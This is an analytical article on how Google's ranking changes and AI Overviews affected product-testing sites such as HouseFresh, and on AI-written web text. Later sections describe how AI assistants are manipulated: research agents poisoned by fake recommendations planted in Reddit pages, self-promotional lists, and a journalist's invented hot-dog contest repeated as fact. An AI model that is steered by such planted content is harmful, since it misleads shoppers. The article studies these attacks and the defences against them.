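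By October 2025 HouseFresh's visibility on Google had passed its previous peak. According to PPC Land, Navarro credited "hard work and a lot of luck", along with changes to Google's ranking and its penalties for rented sections on big sites. In *Gisele Navarro on Rebuilding HouseFresh After Google* (2026), an episode of The Unscripted SEO Interview Podcast, she said that HouseFresh is holding its positions but getting fewer and fewer clicks, which she blames on AI Overviews. She also said that she no longer checks rankings, so this is an impression rather than a measurement.

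The recovery shows that a good reputation can help a product-testing site regain its readers, but few small sites are covered by Nieman Lab and one of YouTube's biggest technology channels. PPC Land found few comparable recoveries. The British gaming site GGRecon closed, and the Spanish car site Test Coches lost about 3 million monthly readers. Travel Lemming, a travel site, says it lost more than 95% of its traffic from Google. These are the publishers' own accounts, and sites that gained readers from the same updates have no reason to publicize it.

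### Who took the readers?

AI answers can't have caused HouseFresh's original losses, because Google made AI Overviews a standard part of American search only in May 2024, two months after the traffic had collapsed. Mass-produced AI blogs aren't an obvious cause either, since the competitors HouseFresh named were mostly famous magazines. Some well-known publishers did use AdVon's reviews, which involved AI to a disputed extent, but the complaint about Better Homes & Gardens would be the same if people had written every word.

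The magazines' behaviour is harder to separate from Google's. Big publishers were producing more pages aimed at shoppers. An anonymous former Dotdash Meredith employee, the only source for the claim, told HouseFresh that the company practised "keyword swarming", publishing about ten articles on a topic to push a smaller site down the results. But HouseFresh had grown for three years while competing with magazines, and its traffic fell just as Google changed its ranking systems. The lift that Navarro remembers from March 2025 came after Google had tightened its rule on rented sections and before the Linus Tech Tips video. That timing fits her view that removing some large competitors helped.

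Google says a page can drop in a core update without being bad, and compares this to revising a list of 20 favourite restaurants, where a new favourite pushes another one off. Google's staff met 20 or so publishers in October 2024. Attendees quoted by PPC Land said the staff told them there was "nothing wrong" with many of the affected sites' content, and that the engineers couldn't identify why particular sites had dropped. Pandu Nayak, a senior search scientist, apologised but wouldn't promise a recovery.

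PPC Land also cites an analysis by Moz, which sells SEO software and scores how well known brands are. Sites that had lost traffic averaged 37 on this score, against 50 to 52 for the others. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that Google was using fame as a substitute for quality.

*HouseFresh after Google* (Rivera, 2026) reports that engineers and publishers at the same meeting discussed how software could recognise "a real human piece of content", but nobody found an answer. Akerlof's car buyers had the same trouble telling good from bad, except that in web search one company chooses on behalf of nearly everyone.

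### Clicks lost to AI answers

An AI answer can cost a reviewer money even when it draws on the right reviewer's work. Navarro says that Google's AI answers use HouseFresh's images and video and mention it by name, but that the product's link opens a shopping panel instead of her review. In Akerlof's model, good sellers leave because buyers can't recognise quality, whereas HouseFresh would lose the commission even though Google's software had used its tests and the reader had found them useful.

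The best evidence on the size of this loss comes from an experiment by Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen. PPC Land reports that in early 2026 they recruited 1,065 desktop Chrome users and used a browser extension to hide AI Overviews from a randomly chosen group for two weeks. When an AI Overview appeared, it reduced clicks on unpaid results by 39.8% and increased searches with no click by 34.5%. The researchers write in ProMarket that clicks on ads didn't change.

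Other estimates vary, partly because they measure different things. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that users clicked on a result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. Some of that gap may arise because AI Overviews appear for simple questions that need no click. Ahrefs' *New Research* (2026) reports a 58% lower click-through rate for top-ranked pages, comparing December 2025 with December 2023, but only about 20% for pages in tenth place. Other changes to Google's results over those two years may have contributed. *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026), by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, found that the decline of 2025 didn't continue into January and February 2026.

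Wikipedia lost much less. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared about 500,000 English articles with the German versions of the same articles before and after May 2024. Most readers of the German versions were in countries that didn't yet have AI Overviews by default. Average monthly visits from search fell from 4,222.1 to 3,559.1 for the English articles and from 624.5 to 556.8 for the German ones, so the relative change was

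$$\frac{3{,}559.1 / 4{,}222.1}{556.8 / 624.5} - 1 \approx -5.5\%$$

A comparison with French articles gave an estimate of −4.8%. This method assumes that English and German traffic would have changed in proportion without AI Overviews, which might not hold if, for example, Americans took up ChatGPT faster than Germans did. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if AI Overviews caused the whole difference and affected only American readers, those readers' visits fell by about 14%.

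For affiliate pages, the loss is probably between these estimates. The September 2026 audit of AI product advice found an AI Overview in 38% of its shopping searches. If each one cuts clicks by 39.8%, as in the experiment, shopping sites lose about 15% of their clicks from search. Suppose a tester spends $580 on a guide, a bulk publisher spends 20 cents, and each guide earns $720. A 15% drop in income cuts the bulk publisher's profit by 15%, to about $612, but cuts the tester's by 77%, from $140 to $32, because the purifiers still cost the same.

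Display advertising is vulnerable in the same way. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that well over half of the pages that AI Overviews cited carried display ads, so their publishers earn less when readers don't visit. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that even a large publisher, Business Insider, cut 21% of its staff after its search traffic fell by 55% in three years, although that period began before AI answers existed.

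Some sites may gain. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study in which Reddit communities became more active after exposure to AI Overviews, which often link to Reddit. HouseFresh gets some readers from AI assistants, but Navarro says they stay for about two minutes, compared with six to eight for readers from Reddit or YouTube. She thinks the readers from AI assistants have already chosen a product and only want to check it.

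HouseFresh still lets AI companies' crawlers read its tests. Navarro allows this because readers had written to her about useless purifiers they bought during a wildfire, when her site was hard to find. She would rather an assistant use her work without paying than recommend a bad machine.

### Is the web becoming more alike?

If testers give up, readers may still find plenty of purifier reviews that repeat the same claims. Dolezal and colleagues looked for this loss of variety across the web. They took 33 monthly samples of pages that the Internet Archive had first saved between August 2022 and May 2025, aiming for 10,000 addresses a month and allowing only one per site. They kept the longest paragraph from each page, dropping pages that weren't in English or whose longest paragraph had fewer than 100 words. They used Pangram's commercial detector to estimate how much of each month's text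 was AI-generated or AI-assisted. A grant from Pangram covered the cost of using the detector, and the researchers say they applied for the grant after choosing it.

They tested six common fears about AI text by choosing a measure for each and checking whether it rose or fell with the monthly share of AI text. They also asked Americans whether they shared each fear, collecting 903 responses from 853 people, or about 300 per statement.

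| Fear | What the researchers measured | People who agreed | Correlation with AI text | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer distinct ideas | Similarity in meaning between pages | 60.9% | 0.47 | 0.004 |
| More false information | Share of checked claims that were false | 75.1% | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| Artificial cheerfulness | Share of pages with a positive tone | 72.0% | 0.56 | 0.0003 |
| Fewer links to sources | Outbound links per 1,000 words | 69.9% | −0.12 | 0.48 |
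| Longer, emptier text | How far a file of the text could shrink | 60.7% | −0.02 | 0.89 |
| One uniform style | Shared three-character sequences | 83.0% | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The published percentages for false information add up to 110% (75.1% agreeing, 14.3% neutral and 20.6% disagreeing), so at least one is wrong. If the error is in the first figure, the correct one is 65.1%, which is still a majority. People who seldom used AI were more likely to share the fears than regular users (88.3% against 76.2%, excluding neutral answers).

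Only the fears about ideas and cheerfulness found support. To compare ideas, the researchers turned each text into a list of 384 numbers and calculated the cosine similarity of pairs of texts,

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have little to do with each other. AI pages averaged 0.070 and other pages 0.053. That is a third higher, but two random AI pages are still almost unrelated.

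The effect on the web as a whole is smaller still. If 35% of new pages involve AI, about 12% of random pairs consist of two AI pages. If an AI page resembles a human page no more than two human pages resemble each other, the average similarity of all pairs rises from 0.0526 to about 0.0547, or 4%. A reader comparing ten lists of air purifiers could notice far more repetition, but the study didn't compare pages on the same topic.

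Subject matter might also explain part of the result. He and Govindan found that AI-dominant sites are more often commercial and far less often personal. A thousand plumbers' websites will resemble each other more than a thousand personal ones, whoever writes them, and their tone will be more positive. The average score for positive tone was 0.70 on AI pages and 0.34 on the rest. AI text also became more common over the period, so anything else that rose steadily between 2022 and 2025 would correlate with it.

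AI could still have an effect despite the four null results. With 33 monthly samples, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 in either direction to be statistically significant. The estimate of 0.24 for uniform style is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.1 to 0.5. The test compared sequences of three characters, so it would probably miss the shared outlines that Madler found in AI-written company posts.

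The test of accuracy was weaker still. Fifty people checked claims from five articles each, or fewer than eight articles a month. They counted a claim as false only if reliable evidence contradicted it. A claim like "The ear cups stayed comfortable on long runs" would pass, because nobody can refute it from published sources, even if the publisher never owned the headphones. The measure of links has a similar problem with affiliate pages, since it counts an affiliate link to Amazon as much as a link to a laboratory report.

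### Training on AI text

Some of this text will end up in the training data of future language models. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that this can cause "model collapse". They trained a model on text, trained the next model on its output, and repeated the process. Rare content disappeared first, and the later models produced increasingly narrow or garbled output. Keeping a tenth of the original text in each round reduced the damage considerably.

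Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued the same year that replacing the old data was the main problem. In a simple statistical model, if one round adds an error of $E$, then $n$ rounds of replacement add up to $nE$. If each round's output instead joins a growing pool that includes the original data, the total error stays below

$$E\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \cdots\right) = \frac{\pi^2}{6}E \approx 1.64E$$

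because each new batch makes up a smaller part of the pool. Their experiments with language models also found that accumulating data prevented collapse. The web is closer to this second case, since old human writing remains available. Dolezal and colleagues nevertheless consider collapse a practical concern for the first stage of training, when models learn from huge amounts of web text, and say it is unclear what happens when many different models learn from each other's output.

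Old human writing is less useful for judging new air purifiers. A developer can keep every review HouseFresh has published and still have no measurements of a machine that came out last week, unless somebody can afford to buy one and test it with burning incense.

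## What happens when AI assistants draw on these pages?

An AI assistant has to search the web to recommend a new air purifier, and it may find HouseFresh's review, a bulk publisher's page or both.

### From a question to an answer

The assistant first turns the shopper's question into one or more searches. Seer Interactive's *The Proof* describes how an older version of ChatGPT responded when asked for an agency good at combining SEO with search advertising. ChatGPT searched for the top agencies of each kind and merged the lists, although neither list was about combining the two. Searches like these closely resemble the "best" queries that bulk publishers write for.

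A search system then retrieves pages, and they often aren't the ones in the ordinary results. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, ran 11,500 queries on Google in December 2025. In a sample of real users' queries, 51.5% produced an AI Overview. The researchers compared its sources with the first page of results using the Jaccard similarity,

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

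which is the number of pages on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For questions about retail products it averaged 0.12. With about nine pages on each list, that means only about two in common, so a page can feed an AI answer without ranking on Google's first page.

AI Overviews also drew less on popular, government and educational sites, and on sites that block Google's AI crawler. A reviewer who blocks the crawler to protect original tests may therefore make AI Overviews more likely to draw on pages without original tests.

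An AI assistant's language model selects from what a search returns. *E-GEO* (Bagga, Farias and colleagues, 2025) describes a shopping assistant in which a search system picks a short list of products and a language model reorders them to suit the request. The model can identify a page that discusses small bedrooms, but it can't determine from the text whether the writer ever used the air purifier under review. Sometimes it also receives very little text. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) found that three research agents, which run many searches and write a report, usually got only about 25 words of a Reddit page because Reddit blocks simple downloads.

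Finally, the assistant attaches citations, which don't always support the text beside them. Xu and colleagues split AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages didn't support 11% of them. A page can also influence an answer without being cited, which makes its effect hard to trace.

### How many cited pages are AI-written?

*Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity with 712 English questions about politics, health and the environment, so its results are not direct evidence about shopping. The four assistants cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers could extract the text of 19,154. The detector Pangram labelled about 16% of these AI-generated and 82.5% human-written, with the rest uncertain.

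Copilot had the highest share of AI-generated sources, at 27.8%, followed by Gemini (14.7%), Perplexity (9.4%) and ChatGPT (7.3%). ChatGPT's figure is probably too low, because the researchers seem to have divided by all the pages it cited, including those whose text they couldn't extract.

Of the domains with readable pages, 28% had at least one AI-generated page among those cited. Two-thirds of these domains had exactly one, so the figure is less worrying than it sounds next to 16%. These domains include the US government's archive of medical papers, where a scientist may simply have used AI to polish an article. They also include factually.co, an "AI-powered research tool" with the statement "Accuracy is hard" on its homepage. Most of the AI-generated pages were on sites that the assistants rarely cited, and the 25 most-cited domains held only 2.9% of them.

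The true share of AI text may be higher, because Pangram misses some of it. The researchers ran Pangram on 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written, and it missed 31.4% of them, assuming that AI wrote them all. If it missed the same proportion of AI-written pages among those cited and wrongly flagged none, the corrected share would be 0.16 / 0.686, or about 23%.

For comparison, Graphite classified 14% of the articles ranking on Google as mostly AI text, while the figure for new articles was about half. The assistants therefore don't seem to rely on AI text much more than ordinary search does, though the studies used different questions and detectors. However, *User First Intelligence* (2026) summarises a study by Kakimov and colleagues that suggests a preference for AI text. On questions that could affect people's health or money, Google's AI Overviews cited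 AI-generated documents more often than human-written ones, even after the researchers accounted for how high the search system had ranked each document.

### When most of the sources are copies

In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) of the Korean search company Naver tested what happens when AI text makes up most of the available pages. They collected ten Google results for each of 1,000 questions with known answers. GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap model, then wrote 20 more pages per question, each combining several of the originals into an article optimised for search. The researchers added these one at a time until 20 of the 30 pages were AI-written. They ranked the pages with the keyword method BM25 and, separately, with a language model.

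| AI share of all pages | AI share of top ten (keywords) | AI share of top ten (language model) | Correct answers (keywords) | Correct answers (language model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
| 33% | 42.9% | 45.1% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 50% | 68.1% | 76.0% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 67.7% | 70.2% |

With random ranking, AI pages would have filled 67% of the top ten in the last row. They filled about 80%, so each AI page was roughly twice as likely as an original to get in. Researchers have found that neural retrievers tend to rank AI text higher, which may explain some of this, but the keyword method has no such systematic tendency, and the AI pages contained keywords chosen to help them rank.

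Answers stayed accurate because these AI pages were good. Another model judged 66.8% of them correct, compared with 51.7% of the original pages. The difference is plausible because an article that combines several pages can include an answer that some of them lack.

Yu and colleagues call this state "deceptively healthy". The AI pages were recombined from what people had already written, so they can't replace the originals as a source of new facts. For example, if a manufacturer puts a weaker fan in its purifier, 20 rewrites of an old review will still recommend the purifier.

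Copies also make agreement less informative. Suppose three reviewers compare two purifiers, and each independently picks the better one 70% of the time. The majority will be right with probability

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$$

If two of the reviews are AI rewrites of the third, all three will always agree but be right only 70% of the time. An assistant that treats agreement as evidence would be more confident and less accurate. The experiment couldn't detect this problem, because it measured average accuracy on questions with settled answers and kept all the originals available.

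In the adversarial condition, a model wrote pages meant to mislead. It produced clickbait without seeing the originals, then replaced names and figures with plausible but wrong ones. Only 38.4% of these pages were correct. When they made up 67% of the pool, they filled 19% of the top ten results under keyword ranking and almost none under the language model's ranking. The model that wrote the answers hardly ever cited them. Answer accuracy fell from 68.2% to 65.6% with keyword ranking and barely changed with the language model's ranking.

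That is encouraging, but accuracy wasn't the only difference between the misleading pages and the helpful ones. The misleading pages also didn't draw on pages that already ranked well, so the language model may have rejected them because they matched the question poorly. A harder test would use a page that copied a good review and changed only its top pick.

### Companies that rank themselves first

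Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means shaping pages so that AI answers cite or recommend them. A manufacturer can do this by publishing clear measurements of its purifier or by publishing fake customer reviews. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026) uses the term only for planting fake content, which is narrower than most marketers' usage.

GEO appeals more to sellers than to affiliates, because a seller can benefit from a recommendation even if nobody visits the page it came from. Sellers may therefore pay to appear on affiliates' lists, as SellerRocket's customers did, or publish their own lists and rank themselves first.

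Lists of this general kind are a large part of what assistants read. For *Do Self-Promotional “Best” Lists Boost ChatGPT Visibility?* (Allsopp, 2025), Ahrefs asked ChatGPT for 750 recommendations of software, products and marketing agencies. "Best" lists on blogs, whoever published them, made up 43.8% of the sources. In a sample of the cited lists, 35% were on domains with few good links from other sites. A recommended company's own list appeared in 34% of software answers but only 4% of product answers. Shoe and toaster makers seldom publish lists of rival products, so other people's lists probably matter more for the goods that affiliates usually cover.

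In *Self-promotional listicles analysis*, a study for Peec AI, Wells (2026) examined 232,000 citations of software lists. About 11% went to lists in which the publisher promoted its own product. The share was 3.6% for ChatGPT and just over 10% for Perplexity and Google's AI Mode, and it didn't fall between December 2025 and February 2026.

However, an assistant can cite a list without recommending the company that wrote it. Ray (2026), in *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, checked Google's AI Overviews for 100 business software searches on three dates between April and June 2026. The Overviews cited self-promotional lists 323 times, but in 224 of those (69%) the answer didn't recommend the publisher. For "best help desk software", Google cited a list by Pylon that ranked Pylon first, but recommended three better-known companies from the same list, including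 Zendesk.

Ray thinks Google has changed how it treats these lists, and that a small company's list may now count in its competitors' favor. The first idea is hard to check without the same measurement from before the change. As for the second, Zendesk is so well known that Google would probably have recommended it without Pylon's list.

*Self-Promotional Content Works—Until It Backfires* (Makosiewicz, 2026) describes an experiment Ahrefs ran on its own brands, using 34 pages that promoted either its established software or its new conference, Ahrefs Evolve. Ahrefs then collected 9,886 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Copilot. The conference newly appeared in 72 combinations of question and assistant, and 82% of these new mentions came in answers that cited one of Ahrefs' pages. For the software, the figure was 6%, because the assistants already had plenty of other sources.

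Results also varied by assistant. For one question about conferences, Copilot went from almost never naming Evolve to naming it in 65% of its answers in May, while ChatGPT never named it. Even when an assistant cited one of the conference pages, it left Evolve out 43% of the time. Between a page's first and last citation, it was cited on only about one day in three. Ahrefs had no similar unpromoted conference for comparison, so ordinary publicity may explain some of the increase. Still, the difference between the results for the conference and the software suggests that self-promotion works best on subjects few others have written about.

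### The hot-dog champion

Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, tried this on a subject that nobody had written about. In the first half of 2026 he published an article on his personal website ranking the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He invented a contest in South Dakota and put himself first, ahead of some real journalists, who had given permission, and some fictional ones. He says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the results as fact within 24 hours.

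He had no competition. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data showed practically no searches for the topic. As with Weldborough's hot springs, no accurate page contradicted the false one. Someone trying to promote a bad air purifier would have to compete with thousands of existing pages.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider later tried to take the title with an article about another invented contest, but the AI still named Germain. He suspects this was because more pages mentioned his claim by then, including his BBC article explaining that it was false, which may therefore have helped to spread the error.

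Germain told Scientific American that he had also found companies influencing AI answers about health products and personal finance. Google and OpenAI told him they knew about the problem and were working on it. He also mentioned a study in which ChatGPT cited lists where companies ranked themselves in about 44% of cases. This appears to be Allsopp's 43.8% figure, which covers "best" lists by any publisher, not just those in which companies ranked themselves.

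### Shifting a recommendation

Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech gave three open-source research agents 176 questions on 11 topics that many pages already cover, such as antivirus software, dating apps and where to have brunch. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites where the public can post, mostly Reddit. The agents repeatedly retrieved the same pages for differently worded questions. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a set of product comparisons.

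The researchers then added a short recommendation for an invented product or business to one frequently retrieved page per topic. They changed only the copy that reached the agent and posted nothing online. To mislead a user, the agent had to retrieve the altered page (event $E$) and then name the invented entity in its report (event $M$), so

$$\Pr(M) = \Pr(E) \times \Pr(M \mid E)$$

The invented entity appeared in about 31% of reports by the agent Co-STORM (0.606 × 0.506), 37% of those by STORM and 22% of those by OmniThink.

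The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 38% to 51%, as a share of all reports. In the detailed results, that range applies only to cases where the agent had retrieved the altered text. Truelogic's *Google Extends Spam Enforcement to AI-Generated Answers; Cornell Research Reveals Detection Challenge* (2026) repeats the abstract's error.

Product comparisons were among the harder targets. When Co-STORM and STORM retrieved the altered page, they named the invented product in 14% and 18% of reports, respectively, compared with 89% and 70% for brunch restaurants. An agent asked about two particular vacuum cleaners has little reason to mention a third. Each topic had few questions, so these percentages are rough.

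After a draft of the paper became public, moderators of a Reddit forum on supplements said spammers were already targeting them this way. The researchers responded by simulating an attack on 460 questions about supplements, and the agent named a nonexistent compound in 46 of its reports.

It is unclear how well these results apply to commercial assistants. The three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was already old by 2026, and the researchers didn't attack commercial systems because that would have meant posting false claims on the live web. They did count citations, and found that sites that allow public posting supplied 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations but only 0.4% of OpenAI Deep Research's, so the two companies' products may differ a lot in how exposed they are.

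### Why filtering is hard

An assistant could ignore every site where the public can post. When Zhang and colleagues blocked eight such sites for Co-STORM, another model's rating of the reports fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The paper describes this as a loss of quality, but the drop is tiny. A better objection to blocking these sites is that the rating may not capture what the assistant loses, since a forum is one of the few places where someone might learn that a purifier's fan starts to rattle after a year.

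Blocking forums also does nothing about companies' own blogs. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* sorts pages by who can publish on them, separating sites under editorial control from shops and from sites open to anyone. These categories are a sensible guide to how easily an outsider could plant a claim, but AdVon's reviews appeared under the names of established publications. An assistant that trusted editorial sites would have trusted those reviews, including the ones credited to Drew Ortiz.

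Screening the text itself is also difficult because a genuine customer and a marketer can write exactly the same sentence about a restaurant. As Zhang told 404 Media for *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, a moderator can hardly forbid people to recommend a good one. Software that looks for unnatural text didn't reliably detect the altered passages either. The researchers tested Binoculars and two simpler measures on 300 altered passages and 300 ordinary ones. The best measure rated the altered passage as more suspicious in about 68% of random pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The altered passages were also more fluent than ordinary comments, so a filter for strange-looking text would have removed real users' comments first.

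Checking the finished report is no easier, because one false recommendation among several good ones changes the report very little. Reports with an invented entity were more similar to the clean report on the same question than clean reports on the same topic were to each other.

Reddit told 404 Media that it has been removing manipulated content for 20 years and will ask suspicious automated accounts to prove that a person runs them. This check could reduce planted comments, but it wouldn't stop an employee from posting one by hand.

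### Can better models discount weak sources?

Bagga and colleagues had language models rewrite Amazon product descriptions to rank higher with five AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Given a simple instruction, the best rewriters raised a product by an average of less than 0.6 places on a list of ten, and some rewriters lowered it. When the researchers told the ranking models to flag misleading descriptions, blatant manipulation tended to backfire. This defence probably works less well against a plainly worded, specific lie, such as a false noise rating, because the model can't measure the noise.

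Assistants may also be choosing better pages. Xu and colleagues found that the domains cited in AI Overviews were more credible than those in the results shown alongside them. Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews use fewer popular and institutional sites, but the two findings can both be true because a specialist site can be credible without being popular. Seer Interactive's *The Listicle Window Is Closing in AI Search* reports that AI answers have begun citing fewer listicles. Wells found no fall in the self-promotional share, but his data ended in February 2026, before Ray's began.

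Ray found that the companies Google recommended usually had far more links and mentions elsewhere than the self-promoting companies it left out. Favouring companies with more links and mentions is a reasonable defence against those described as the best only on their own websites. But small sites that test products also have few links and mentions. An assistant that relied on reputation would have favoured Better Homes & Gardens over HouseFresh on the Molekule purifier.

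## What have search engines done about it, and has it worked?

Google's AI answers draw on the same index as its ordinary search results, so when Google removes a page as spam, it disappears from both. Google's spam rules therefore also affect people who ask its AI which air purifier to buy.

### Why Google doesn't ban AI text

Google used to treat automatically generated text as spam. In April 2022, Google employee John Mueller said that text from machine-learning tools was "still automatically generated content" and broke the guidelines (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse*). Ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, Google (2023) said that appropriate use of AI was acceptable and that automation was spam only if its main purpose was to manipulate rankings.

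In March 2024 Google added three policies. The first, on scaled content abuse, replaced the old rule on automatic text and forbids producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings rather than help users, whether people or software wrote the pages. The second, on expired domain abuse, forbids buying a lapsed web address and filling it with pages of little value, such as affiliate content on a site that once belonged to a government agency. The third, on site reputation abuse, forbids putting another company's pages on a trusted site mainly to exploit that site's ranking strength.

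An older policy covers "thin affiliation", in which a site copies product descriptions and reviews from the shop and adds only the link. Google says good affiliate pages offer more, such as original reviews, "rigorous testing and ratings" or product comparisons.

Google's main argument for ignoring how a page was written is that people can mass-produce bad pages too. It says nobody would have thought it reasonable to ban all human writing when content farms did so. Automation also produces useful pages, such as weather forecasts and sports scores. Rijo adds a practical reason for not banning AI text, since light editing can disguise it. A ban would also penalize someone who tests six purifiers and has a model tidy up the write-up, but not a freelancer who invents a review by hand.

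The drawback is that Google can't observe a publisher's purpose and has to infer it from the pages. It also publishes no limit on how many pages a site may add, or how fast, so publishers can't be sure in advance whether they will break the rule. But a published limit would be easy to exploit, because bulk publishers could stop just below it.

Google also pays people to rate samples of its results. Google's *Search Quality Evaluator Guidelines* (2025) tell these raters to grade a page "Lowest" if nearly all of its main content is copied, paraphrased or AI-generated with little effort, originality or added value. The use of AI alone doesn't determine the grade, and raters who strongly suspect scaled content abuse after looking at several pages should give "Lowest" even if they can't tell whether AI was involved.

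The ratings don't directly change a page's position. Google says it uses them to evaluate its ranking systems, and PPC Land (2026) reports that they also help train those systems. Raters face some of the same difficulties as readers. The guidelines suggest that they check for copied text by searching for a sentence from the page in quotation marks, which won't work if a model has reworded everything. The guidelines say paraphrased text is much harder to recognise, and suggest looking for leftover phrases such as "As an AI language model".

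### Three sites under the rules

Someone who measures six air purifiers and uses a language model to edit the review is unlikely to be penalized under these policies. The measurements are original, and Google's guidance describes AI as useful for adding structure to original content. Google suggests explaining how a page was made if readers might wonder, but doesn't require it. It does require sellers to label AI-generated titles and descriptions in the product data they submit to its Merchant Center.

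A site with 500 unedited AI-written listicles fits Google's first example of scaled content abuse, using AI to generate many pages "without adding value for users". If the lists reword sellers' descriptions, they also resemble its second example, scraped text that software has translated or filled with synonyms. The publisher could reply that the pages were meant to help people, but that would be more convincing for 500 descaling guides based on the machines' manuals than for unsupported product rankings.

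Coupon sections on newspaper websites are harder to judge, and Google has changed its position on them. In 2024 it said a section was safe if the newspaper was actively involved, for instance by getting coupons directly from shops instead of from a service that distributes them widely. Its September 2025 rater guidelines still listed a news site's white-label coupons, which an outside service supplies, as a likely example of abuse.

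Google's current policy gives the example of a newspaper that runs a discount-code section with help from a specialist company. The section uses separate software, and some of its codes are available elsewhere. Google says it is unlikely to act because the newspaper selects the offers, takes editorial responsibility, discloses the commercial purpose and links to the section from its homepage. It may still act against a newspaper that merely rents out the space. Google looks at design, quality, authorship and duplication to decide how much control the host has, but says none is decisive alone.

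Google has made a similar change to its treatment of freelance work. One example of abuse in the 2025 guidelines was a site that expands into a new subject mainly with freelance articles because they will rank better on that site. Under the current policy, Google is unlikely to act against a news site's new cooking section with affiliate links if a named freelancer writes original articles for it under the site's supervision. The earlier wording probably explains why publishers such as Forbes worried about using freelancers at all.

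### How Google enforces the rules

| Measure | What Google does | Notice to the site's owner | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking update | Changes how it scores pages in general | No individual notice | Improve the site and wait for Google to reassess it |
| Spam update | Improves its automated spam detection | No individual notice | Remove the spam and wait, usually for months |
| Manual action | Has a person review the site, then penalises some or all of it | Message in Search Console | Fix the problem and ask for reconsideration |
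| Removal from the index | Stops pages from appearing at all | Message if a manual action caused it | Depends on the reason for removal |

A ranking update can lower the ranking of a page that breaks no rule. A manual action may lead to removal from the index. Google's automated spam system is called SpamBrain.

A penalty can also cut off ad income and paid traffic. According to Rijo, Google's publisher rules forbid its ads on pages that break its search spam policies. Since December 2024, Google has also rejected ads that lead to pages it removed from search through a manual action. This makes it harder to replace lost visitors by buying ads, but it doesn't affect commissions from Amazon.

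Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) says that moving offending pages to another established site may create the same problem there. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Clarified Site Reputation Abuse Policy & Manual Actions* reports that moving them to another part of the same site may look like an attempt to evade the penalty and lead to a broader one. Moving them to a new domain is much safer, because a new domain has no reputation to exploit.

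### Enforcement in 2026

Google's first spam update of the year began on 24 March and finished in a record 19.5 hours. Google didn't say what kinds of spam it targeted. On 15 May, Google clarified that its spam policies also apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode, and its definition of spam now includes attempts to manipulate AI answers. *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* (Ticong, 2026) connects the change to the BBC investigation behind Thomas Germain's hot-dog experiment.

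The scope of the change is less clear. PPC Land says it covers "inauthentic mentions", such as arranging for other sites to praise a product. Google's spam policies page has no section on these, and the wording PPC Land quotes is milder, that seeking such mentions "isn't as helpful as it might seem". Google again has to infer the purpose when a company ranks itself first on its own blog, because the company might be trying to manipulate AI answers or might just be advertising.

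The second spam update ran from 24 to 26 June, according to TechWyse's *Google's June Spam Update Is Complete* (2026). Search Engine Journal's *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* cites the Cornell Tech experiments with planted recommendations as a reason the new wording will be hard to enforce. If a marketer plants a false recommendation in a Reddit thread, demoting the thread would also hide the honest comments.

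In July, Montti (2026) wrote in *Google May Be Penalizing AI-Generated Content As Thin Content* that Google might be using a broader definition of thin content to penalise AI-written pages. A third spam update ran from 18 to 21 August.

In GSQi's *Google's August 2026 Spam Update* (2026), Glenn Gabe, the consultant who coined the term "Mount AI", describes four unnamed sites that fell in the rankings after this last update. The one closest to a bulk affiliate blog had generated all its categories and product pages from Amazon's data. Some categories were long lists of links without pictures, followed by blocks of text that a detector rated as almost certainly AI-written. The site lost its rankings for more than 14,000 queries, and Gabe doubts that it can recover unless the owner rebuilds it.

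The second site covered a subject on which bad advice can do serious harm. It combined template pages for many countries with AI text and lost its rankings for over 200,000 queries. The third had about 250,000 pages, which sent visitors to an even riskier site when they clicked. Gabe was surprised that Google hadn't removed it from the index.

The fourth site had 1.5 million indexed pages, about 85% of them product pages made from templates. The other 225,000 or so included what looked like genuine contributions from users. All parts of the site fell, so the update may have demoted some of these contributions along with the spam.

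These cases show what some of the affected sites looked like, but not how well the update worked. Gabe found the sites because they had fallen or because their owners asked him for help. Suppose 1,000 thin Amazon affiliate sites rank on Google and an update demotes 50 of them. A consultant who studies only those 50 may conclude that Google has cracked down on thin affiliate sites, although 95% of them escaped.

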